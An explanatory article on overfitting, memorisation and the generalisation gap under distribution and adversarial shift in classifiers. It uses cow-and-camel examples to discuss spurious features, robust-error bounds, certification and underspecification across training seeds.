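# Overfitting and the generalisation gap when an adversary shifts the inputs

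## What do overfitting, memorisation and adversarial shift mean?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts the function's parameters, often millions of them, until its answers agree with a set of examples that people have already labelled. A classifier overfits when this adjustment keeps improving its accuracy on those examples but not on new ones. A classifier can also fail because someone deliberately chooses new inputs that it gets wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message until it passes the filter. The two failures look alike, since in both a classifier that did very well on its training examples later does badly, but they can have different causes.

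### Training and the usual test

The algorithm measures error with a loss, which is a penalty for each answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the simplest loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaged over every input the classifier might meet, this loss is the probability of a mistake. Practical training mostly uses a smoother loss that also penalises uncertainty. Under the common logarithmic loss, a right answer with 99% confidence has a loss of about 0.01, and the same answer with 60% confidence has a loss of about 0.51. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and training searches for parameters that make it small.

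Low training loss is only a means to low loss on inputs the classifier has not seen. The usual check is to shuffle the labelled examples, hold some out of training, and measure the error on those. Shuffling makes the held-out examples a sample from the same source as the training examples, called the training distribution, so this is a same-distribution test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier has to be roughly right over a region of inputs that holds most of the distribution's probability to pass this test, but can be wrong everywhere else.

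Shuffling also discards information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar blends of writers. Mixing them discarded the evidence about which properties of a digit stay stable from one writer to the next.

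### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues also give the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it had reached a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

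With invented numbers, the training set might contain 1,000 photographs: 450 of cows on grass, 50 of cows on sand, 450 of camels on sand and 50 of camels on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 900 right, an error of 10%. Its error is also about 10% on held-out photographs from the same source, so that test gives no reason for alarm. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 90% of the cows stand on sand and 90% of the camels on grass, the same rule has an error of 90%.

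People often retell the cow-and-camel example as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, credits a trained cow-and-camel network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), but they did not train one. They ran a few photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on a pasture but left "cow" out of its top five tags for two pictures taken at the seaside. Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a network on 13,553 images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. With empty frames removed, the error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

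That is a large effect, but the background is not its only cause. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, and the ratio between them rose slightly. A new site also changes the camera, angle and lighting, and some background remains inside the box.

The same problem of identifying the cause affects newer work on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a test set that sorts photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the uncommon ones. But according to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), the test set's makers split the photographs by CLIP's own accuracy, and a drop in accuracy between groups chosen this way does not by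 itself show that the background caused it.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Overfitting means lowering the training loss in ways that do not lower the loss on new inputs, or that raise it. In the ordinary statistical sense, the new inputs come from the training distribution. The background rule correctly predicts the animal in nine out of ten new photographs from the same source, so it is not a case of overfitting in this sense.

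A model would overfit if one of the 50 cows on sand had a lens scratch in the corner of its photograph and training added the exception "a scratch there means cow". This would lower the training error by one photograph in a thousand. In new photographs, a scratch is as likely to appear with a camel as with a cow, so the exception would not reduce the error there and might slightly increase it. Geirhos and colleagues call such cues overfitting features, meaning that they give the right output on training images but not on new images from the same distribution.

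Memorisation is a narrower idea, and it concerns one example at a time. A classifier has memorised a training example if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a number, in what *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes as the first formal definition:

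memorisation score = P(correct on the example, when it is in the training set) − P(correct on the example, when it is left out)

The score uses probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the starting values of the parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. If 98 of 100 networks trained on all 1,000 photographs label the cow with the scratch correctly, but only 10 of 100 trained on the other 999 do, the score is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Feldman counts a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5, so this label is memorised. An ordinary cow on grass might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other 999 photographs.

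Feldman notes that the average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new examples from the same distribution. If a tenth of the training photographs scored 0.88 and the rest 0.02, the average would be about 0.106, so the expected accuracy on held-out photographs would be about 10.6 percentage points lower than on the training set.

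Computing the score this way requires retraining a separate set of networks for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that reasonably precise scores for a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then in the training data for roughly 70% of the networks and absent for the rest, and comparing the two groups gives estimates for all the examples from the same set of networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. These examples were a mixture of unusual but valid pictures and outliers or mislabelled ones.

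That mixture is why memorisation should be distinguished from overfitting. Memorising a wrong label is useless or harmful, but memorising a rare, genuine kind of cow can help a model recognise the next cow of that kind. Feldman builds a theory on this possibility. *APEX* (2026) relays a warning that what memorisation implies for robustness depends on whether it comes from unusual examples or from noise. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use the same cows and camels example to show how memorised exceptions can hide a model's reliance on the background.

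A low memorisation score means that the rest of the data supports the classifier's answer, but it does not indicate which property of the photograph produced that answer. The ordinary cow on grass scores close to zero, and it would score just as low if the classifier had learned nothing about cows beyond the grass.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a classifier is trained on and the one it is used on. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complain that authors use different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas, and they propose definitions based on which part of the distribution changes. Here x is the input and y is the label.

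In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. In the cow and camel example, covariate shift would occur if the photographer started working at dusk.

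Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of cow photographs and 20% of camel photographs. With equal numbers of each, its error is 12.5%. If 90% of the photographs show camels, its error rises to 18.5%, even though its error rate for each animal hasn't changed.

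Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the inputs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines all three shifts without that restriction, which suits photographs better because the direction of causation between an animal and the label on its picture is not obvious.

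Whether swapping the backgrounds is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If x is the whole photograph, a cow on sand is still a cow, so P(y | x) is unchanged and the swap is a covariate shift. If x is the background alone, half of the photographs show grass both before and after the swap, but the probability that grass goes with a cow falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which is a pure concept shift. The swap therefore reverses the association used by a classifier that relies only on the background, but it changes only the scenery for one that uses the animal's shape.

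### What an adversary adds

These definitions don't specify who or what produces the change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat adversaries as a cause of shift rather than a kind of shift, which seems right, because an adversary can produce any kind. With an adversary, though, the inputs change in response to the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data-generating process is independent of the data miner's actions. This is false in spam or fraud detection, where the adversary finds out what gets past the classifier once it is in use and then changes the inputs.

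An adversarial shift is a distribution shift that someone chooses, within stated limits, in order to raise a given classifier's loss. The definition needs these limits because an adversary without them could replace every photograph with static. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lets the data change only as far as the adversary's assumed capabilities allow.

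The background rule's error rises from 10% to 20% if the photographer moves to a country where only 80% of cows and 80% of camels stand on their usual ground. It rises to 100% if an adversary who knows the rule and can choose where the animals stand puts every cow on sand and every camel on grass. That placement would not fool a classifier that used body shape, so the adversary would try something else, perhaps photographing the animals behind a fence. No fixed set of altered photographs can therefore represent adversarial shift in general, because retraining the classifier changes which photographs are the worst for it.

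An adversary also makes rare mistakes matter more. A blind spot is a region of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and that a same-distribution test rarely samples. If it holds one photograph in 10,000, it adds 0.01 percentage points to the average error, and a test of 1,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely. An adversary who finds the blind spot can send only photographs that fall in it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) concludes that resampling the data collected at design time, as cross-validation does, cannot serve as a security evaluation. For the same reason, the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new inputs minus the training loss, depends on which new inputs are used.

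### Spurious and non-robust features

A feature that predicts well can still be fragile in two ways that an adversary can exploit. A spurious feature, such as grass, is tied to the label in the training distribution but not in the shifted one. A non-robust feature stays tied to the label on unaltered inputs from any distribution, but a small permitted change to the input can reverse the link. One example would be a faint coat texture that differs between cows and camels but is too fine for a person to notice. An attacker could overwrite it by adjusting each pixel very slightly. An adversarial example is an image altered in this way so that the classifier errs while the true label stays the same. A core feature, such as body shape, stays tied to the label in every distribution under consideration.

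*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines how useful a feature is with and without an adversary. If the label y is +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and a feature f is a score computed from the image x, then the feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value of y·f that an adversary can produce by making a permitted change to x. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative.

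Suppose, again with invented numbers, that background, coat texture and body shape each score +1 on 90% of cows and −1 on the rest, with the signs reversed for camels. Each then has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose also that the permitted pixel changes can move the texture score by 2 but the other two scores by only 0.1.

| Feature | Usefulness in training | After the backgrounds are swapped | After the worst small pixel change |
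|---|---|---|---|
| Background (spurious) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Coat texture (non-robust) | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Body shape (core) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training uses only the information in the first column. Ilyas and colleagues say that minimising the loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, and a classifier can learn to use the background for the same reason. The lens scratch would not help the classifier even on a test set from the same distribution. More photographs from the same source would weaken the scratch's correlation with the label, but they would confirm that grass and coat texture predict cows. When a classifier with near-perfect training accuracy fails against an adversary, we therefore need to separate the failures caused by fitting the sample too closely from those caused by learning the training distribution well.

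## How is the generalisation gap defined when an adversary chooses the inputs?

When an adversary chooses the new inputs, the generalisation gap is the highest expected loss on any input distribution the adversary can produce, minus the training loss. The distributions that the adversary's limits allow form the reachable set. This set normally includes the training distribution, since the adversary can always leave the inputs alone. Distributionally robust optimisation is the search for a classifier that minimises the highest expected loss over the reachable set.

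Adding and subtracting the loss on the training distribution splits the gap in two:

gap = (loss on the training distribution − training loss) + (worst reachable loss − loss on the training distribution)

The first bracket is the sampling part, which exists because the classifier learned from a finite sample. The second is the shift part, which exists because the adversary can move away from the distribution that produced the sample. The background rule has a sampling part of zero. Its shift part is 90 percentage points, because its error rises from 10% to 100% when an adversary places the animals. Adding the exception for the scratched photograph lowers the training error to 9.9%, so the sampling part becomes about 0.1 points and the shift part stays at about 90.

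### What more data and an ordinary test can change

If training finds the classifier with the lowest possible training loss, the sampling part cannot be negative on average. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) prove this in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* by comparing two classifiers, each trained on a separately drawn set of the same size from the same source. On the first set, the second classifier's loss cannot be lower than the first's, because the first has the lowest loss there of any classifier available. But the first set is new data for the second classifier, so its average loss there equals its loss on the training distribution.

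More data shrinks this part. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, gives a bound on the error after a shift. Its sampling term is proportional to the square root of V/n, where n is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the term. The bound's other terms measure how far apart the two distributions are and how often their correct labels differ, and they do not depend on n.

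A same-distribution test has the same limit. With 10,000 held-out photographs, it can estimate an error of 10% to within about 0.6 percentage points. That is enough to estimate the sampling part and gives the starting point for the shift part, but it doesn't measure the worst loss the adversary can reach. More training data can still change the shift part indirectly, if it leads to a different classifier. A network trained on enough photographs of cows on sand might learn the cows' shape, but the sampling bound doesn't guarantee this.

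Bennouna and colleagues split a different gap in two. They study adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to raise the current loss, so the training loss is already a worst-case loss. They assume that the trained model and the attack on it are each the best response to the other, which holds for convex losses but perhaps only approximately for neural networks. The gap then equals ordinary overfitting to the altered data plus a non-negative "adversary shift", the extra loss when an attack targets the model itself rather than a model trained on another sample. Both terms come from the finite sample, so they belong to the sampling part of a robust loss in the split used here.

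### Small changes to each input

Suppose the adversary may change each photograph by at most a distance ε, for example by altering every pixel by no more than two brightness levels out of 255. The best attack handles each photograph separately and finds the worst permitted change to it, so:

worst reachable loss = average over inputs of (the highest loss within distance ε of the input)

If the loss counts mistakes, this average is the robust error, the share of inputs for which some permitted alteration causes a mistake. If a classifier that tells cows from camels gets 100 of 1,000 held-out photographs wrong, and the adversary can alter another 250 so that it gets those wrong too, the robust error is 35%, of which the shift part is 25 percentage points.

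The average above takes the worst case for each input separately, but it is also a worst case over distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) both prove that it equals the highest expected loss over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. This distance is the farthest that any probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, under the plan that keeps the longest move as short as possible. Changing every photograph to its worst permitted version produces one of these distributions, so the highest expected loss is at least the average. Every other distribution within ε also comes from moving photographs by at most ε, so its expected loss cannot exceed the average.

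Other Wasserstein distances limit the average distance that inputs move instead of the largest distance. An adversary with an average budget of 1 can leave nine out of ten photographs unchanged and move the tenth by 10. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that the worst case under an average budget is at least as bad as the worst case when the same limit applies to every input.

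Error measured under a limit on each input's movement can be used to bound the error when only the average movement is limited. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that after a shift of Wasserstein size μ, the error is at most the robust error at radius R plus μ/R. The μ/R term is there because when inputs move μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move further than R. With μ = 1 and R = 20, a classifier with a robust error of 35% at radius 20 has an error of at most 40% after any such shift.

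### Reweighting the existing inputs

An adversary who can't alter inputs may still choose which ones to send, as a spammer does by repeating the messages that get through. One way to limit this is to let the adversary make any input at most k times likelier than it was under the training distribution. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of inputs, then:

worst reachable error = min(1, k × e)

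The error cannot be higher, because each misclassified input becomes at most k times as likely. The adversary can reach this value by multiplying the probability of every misclassified input by k and scaling down the other probabilities so that the total is 1. With e = 1% and k = 20, misclassified inputs grow from 1% to 20% of the total. At k = 100, the classifier gets every input it receives wrong.

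The logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, magnifies this when the classifier is confident in its mistakes. It equals −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. The table is for a classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on 99% of inputs and 0.01 on the other 1%.

| Largest permitted increase, k | Worst error | Worst cross-entropy |
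|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reweighting) | 1% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 100% | 4.6 |

A less confident classifier could make the same mistakes but give the true label a probability of 0.4 on them. Its worst error would match the table at every k, but its cross-entropy at k = 100 would be only 0.92. The difference is hard to see when the average is low, since the two classifiers start at 0.06 and 0.02.

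Reweighting has no effect on inputs that the training distribution never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor gives zero. A defender who expects both altered and reweighted inputs can combine the limits on each, as Bennouna and colleagues do. They allow for changes to each input in the training sample and for an adversary who has tampered with a fraction of the training data. They then allow for a reweighting, whose size they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

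The reweighting in their method represents random sampling error. They build the set around the sample rather than the training distribution, so the worst loss over the set can cover both parts of the gap. They prove that, if the tampering and the attacks stay within the assumed limits, the probability that this worst loss is at least as large as the loss under attack approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

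### A free choice among groups

Sometimes an adversary, or a change of circumstances, can alter how common each group is but not the distribution of examples within it. The photographs fall into four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. If any mixture of these groups is reachable, the worst expected loss is the loss on the worst single group, because an average of group losses cannot exceed the largest. The background rule has 0% error on two groups and 100% on the other two, so its worst reachable error is 100%.

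The worst-case error depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. The smallest groups here each hold 5% of the photographs, so sending only cows on sand makes those photographs 20 times more likely. Reweighting individual photographs with k = 20 can therefore produce every mixture of the groups, but it can also produce distributions that no mixture can. A classifier with a 1% error spread evenly over the four groups has a worst-group error of 1%, but an adversary who can pick out individual photographs can raise the classifier's error to 20%. Experiments that measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, also depend on someone having named the right groups.

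### Bounds on the error after a shift

If the size of a shift is known, it limits the damage. For any event, such as "the photograph shows a cow on sand", compare its probability under the two distributions. The total-variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, and it runs from 0 to 1. When the correct labels do not change, a classifier's mistakes are one of these events, which gives:

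error after the shift ≤ error on the training distribution + total-variation distance

In the reweighting example with k = 20, the distance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the bound is 1% + 19% = 20%, which equals the worst error. For the earlier swap of backgrounds, the distance is 0.8 if nothing else about the photographs changes. The bound for the background rule is 10% + 80% = 90%, which is also its true error. The bound is also 90% for a body-shape classifier with a 10% error, although the swap does not change that classifier's error.

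*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a looser version, which uses a divergence equal to twice the total-variation distance and adds the probability that the correct labels differ between the two distributions. If the terms add up to 1 or more, as they do when the divergence is at its maximum of 2, the bound is uninformative because the error can never exceed 100%.

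Small pixel changes can make the bound uninformative. If the original files store brightness as whole numbers and the adversary adds half a level to one pixel of each photograph, no altered photograph is identical to any original. The total-variation distance is then 1, even though nobody could see the difference. The Wasserstein distance remains tiny, so it suits this kind of adversary better.

The total-variation bound also fails for a loss with no upper limit, such as cross-entropy. Moving 1% of the probability onto inputs where the classifier has a loss of 1,000 adds 10 to the average loss.

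Ben-David and colleagues have two objections of their own to total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes account of events that have nothing to do with the classifiers in use. They were studying domain adaptation, in which someone trains on plentiful labelled data from one source, such as one group's email, and then uses the classifier on another. Their second bound considers only a chosen class of classifiers:

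error after the shift ≤ error on the training distribution + D + λ

Two classifiers from the class disagree on some fraction of inputs, and that fraction can differ between the training distribution and the shifted one. D is the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers in the class. It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. λ is the smallest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single classifier in the class achieves.

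The proof compares the trained classifier h with that best classifier, h*. After the shift, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The shift raises their rate of disagreement by at most D. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h after the shift is therefore at most its error on the training distribution, plus D, plus λ, the sum of the errors of h* on the two distributions.

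Suppose the class contains the background rule and a perfect body-shape rule. They disagree on 10% of photographs before the swap and 90% after it, so D = 0.8, and λ = 0 because the shape rule is always right. The bound for the background rule is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which equals its error after the swap. The bound for the shape rule is 0.8, although its error is 0.

Suppose the class contains only the background rule and its reverse, "grass means camel, sand means cow". They disagree on every photograph before and after the swap, so D = 0. But each has an error of 10% on one distribution and 90% on the other, so λ = 1 and the bound is useless. A small D is therefore useful only if some classifier in the class does well on both distributions.

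For classes with a finite VC dimension, Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but doing so adds a further sampling term to the bound. For a pair class built from classifiers of VC dimension 1,000, with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term is about 2, which by itself makes the bound uninformative. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million inputs from each distribution. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence may be hard to estimate in practice, because it requires a search for the pair of classifiers with the largest difference.

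An adversary makes the estimate even harder to obtain because the defender has no sample of the shifted inputs before the attack. The defender can use a sample from last month's attack to estimate D, but only for last month's distribution. If the defender retrains and the adversary responds, both D and λ can change.

### Two classifiers that no ordinary test can separate

Without some knowledge of the shift, training and same-distribution results put no limit on the shift part. A short construction proves this. The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For any two-label classifier f, a second classifier g can match f's labels and confidence on the support and give the opposite label everywhere else. All training and held-out examples come from the support, so f and g have identical losses on them, however many there are.

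If the training photographs never include snow, f might label every animal on snow correctly, in which case g labels every one incorrectly. If an adversary then sends pictures of animals on snow, f's error on those pictures is 0% and g's is 100%.

Training can produce something very close to such a pair, even though nobody would write g on purpose. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each network had to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all of the million training examples: accept a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets also nest properly. The string "()" satisfies both rules and "((" satisfies neither. The shifted test contained only strings like ")(", which have equal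 numbers of each bracket but don't nest properly, so the two rules gave opposite answers on every one.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution. On the shifted strings, one cluster followed the counting rule, which gives accuracy near 0% if nesting is the intended rule, and another mostly followed the nesting rule. The networks differed in depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. Networks with two or three layers could end up with either rule, depending on these settings and the seed.

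A smaller cluster of one-layer networks classified the shifted strings by their first bracket alone. They cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the strings they should reject. These networks therefore behaved differently on the training distribution than off it, much as g does.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports the split even within single training runs, on the task of turning statements into questions. Training loss and accuracy on the training distribution were stable and agreed across seeds, but for some seeds the accuracy on shifted sentences kept rising and falling during training. Stopping a few thousand steps earlier or later could have produced a very different classifier with the same ordinary test score.

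### Underspecification in larger systems

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave an early demonstration of this problem in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. If background and body shape each predict the animal correctly 90% of the time, accuracy does not favour either rule, and the problem is underspecified. If shape were correct only 85% of the time, training would favour the background rule because it is more accurate.

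The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 15% in the second. In their simulations, parameters that fitted the same early data gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

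Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

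The spread was smaller for more natural changes. On ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Some copies seem to be better there, since a spread that large would be unlikely if mistakes were randomly distributed among them (p = 0.002). But all the copies shared the fall from 75.9% to 25.9%, so the choice of seed explains very little of it.

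No adversary chose these image shifts. D'Amour and colleagues came closer to that case in a theoretical analysis of networks with a random, fixed first layer. They compared two networks with independently drawn first layers and the same error on the training distribution, then calculated one small shift to add to every input to increase the first network's error. The shift roughly tripled that error and barely changed the second network's. The second network was no safer, because the same calculation could have targeted it instead.

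Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether networks trained with different random seeds really differ in accuracy. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the best scored 1.4 percentage points above the worst on the ordinary test set. But when he split the test set in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of the difference came from which images happened to be in the test set. Under distribution shift, he found large differences that this kind of chance could not fully explain, which supports the distinction that D'Amour and colleagues drew.

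The same problem affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations for medical imaging to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

### Attacks and certificates

The worst reachable loss is usually impossible to calculate exactly for a neural network, because there are too many permitted changes to try. An attack searches for a change that causes a mistake. The loss from any change it finds is a lower bound on the worst reachable loss. A failed attack doesn't prove that no damaging change exists, because a better search might find one.

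A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the classifier's answer. If that answer is correct, the adversary cannot cause a mistake on that input, so counting certified inputs gives an upper bound on the robust error. Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 100 photographs wrong, an attack succeeds on another 20, and a verifier certifies 60 of the correctly classified ones. The remaining 15 are unresolved, so the robust error on these photographs is between 25% and 40%, which is 20 to 35 percentage points above the ordinary error.

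The upper bound depends on the verifier as well as on the classifier. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used a program that calculates limits on the network's outputs over all the permitted changes, and divides the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose. They gave it five minutes per input and counted any input without a proof by then as uncertified. Certificates can also be wrong because computers round numbers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were incorrect. Even a sound certificate covers only the changes it was computed for, so a proof about faint pixel changes doesn't guarantee robustness to a new background.

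Le and Cao later used certificates to test for underspecification. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. By design, the networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to certify the first 100 test images for each network. At one small limit on the pixel changes, an average of 54.3% of the images were certified, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points.

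The study was small, with only ten networks and 100 images. Some networks may also have low certified shares only because they are hard to verify within five minutes, so true robustness could vary less than the certified shares do. On MNIST, the seeds with high shares on one half of the images kept their advantage on the other half. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the two halves agreed only weakly, so the network with the highest certified share might not keep its lead on new pictures.

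## Why does training favour cues that fail after a shift?

Training can favour a cue like grass because using grass makes the classifier more accurate on the training distribution. But training can also favour grass when body shape alone would classify every animal correctly, which is harder to explain.

### When the core feature is noisy

If the core feature only partly reveals the label, a classifier can make fewer mistakes by also using a spurious feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe a simple case with two measurements. The core measurement equals the label, +1 for a cow or −1 for a camel, plus random noise. The spurious measurement also equals the label plus noise, but only in the training distribution. The most accurate rule for that distribution divides each measurement by the variance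 of its noise, adds the results and takes the sign. (The paper gives the standard deviation as the divisor, but the optimal rule uses the variance.) This rule always gives the spurious measurement some weight.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the core measurement and 2 in the spurious one, so their weights are 1 and 0.25. The core measurement alone gives an accuracy of 84.1%, and adding the spurious one raises it by 2.7 percentage points to 86.8%. If the spurious measurement then reverses, so that it averages −1 for cows and +1 for camels, the combined rule's accuracy falls to 74.9%, which is 9.2 points lower than with the core measurement alone.

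The effect disappears as the core feature becomes more reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.2, classifying by the core measurement alone produces less than one error in a million, and the core measurement gets 100 times the weight of the spurious one. Noise in the core feature therefore can't explain why a network uses the background when the animal's shape is plainly visible.

### Simplicity bias

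Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. If either of two features is enough to fit the training data, gradient descent tends to use the simpler one. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with every 0 above a car and every 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Several standard image networks learned the task almost perfectly, but when the researchers randomised the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Randomising the photographs instead made almost no difference.

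The networks ignored the vehicles even though doing so gained them almost no accuracy, so their reliance on the digit is stronger than the reliance seen with the noisy measurements. It also means that anyone who could change the digit could control the networks' answer.

In this dataset, though, the simple cue was right on every training example. Grass, by contrast, gives the wrong label for one photograph in ten, so a network that uses it still has to fit the exceptions some other way, perhaps by memorising them. The explanation from simplicity bias also relies on the core feature being harder to learn, which need not be true.

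### An easy task that should not fail

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore ask why training fails even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a simple linear rule can use it. They restrict themselves to tasks that meet five constraints, each of which removes an easier explanation:

- The core feature determines the label exactly, which rules out the noisy case above.
- The core feature has the same distribution before and after the shift. Otherwise the new animals might just be harder to recognise. If the training cows score 2 or 3 and the camels −2 or −3, a classifier will put its boundary at 0. It will then be wrong about a cow that scores −0.4, even if the true boundary is at −0.5.
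- Among animals of the same kind, the background is independent of the shape. Otherwise the two could form a joint pattern that separates the classes only in training.
- The spurious feature is a single number with two possible values in training, such as +1 for grass and −1 for sand.
- The classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs.

Breaking the last two constraints can greatly reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the researchers added a second layer of faint pixels to MNIST digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Each added pixel agreed with the class 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. A single pixel that agrees 55% of the time predicts the class only slightly better than chance, but a majority vote of 784 such pixels, if they are independent, is right about 99.7% of the time. When the researchers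 set every added pixel to match the wrong class, the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

In another experiment, they drew a line through one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A ResNet lost at least 27 percentage points of accuracy. The brighter line did no harm in a control version where that channel contained only the line, so the damage came from mixing the line with information that the network needed.

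With all five constraints in place, the simplest task has only four possible inputs: cows and camels, each on grass or sand. Let the core feature be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A linear classifier computes

score = w_core × core + w_sp × spurious + b

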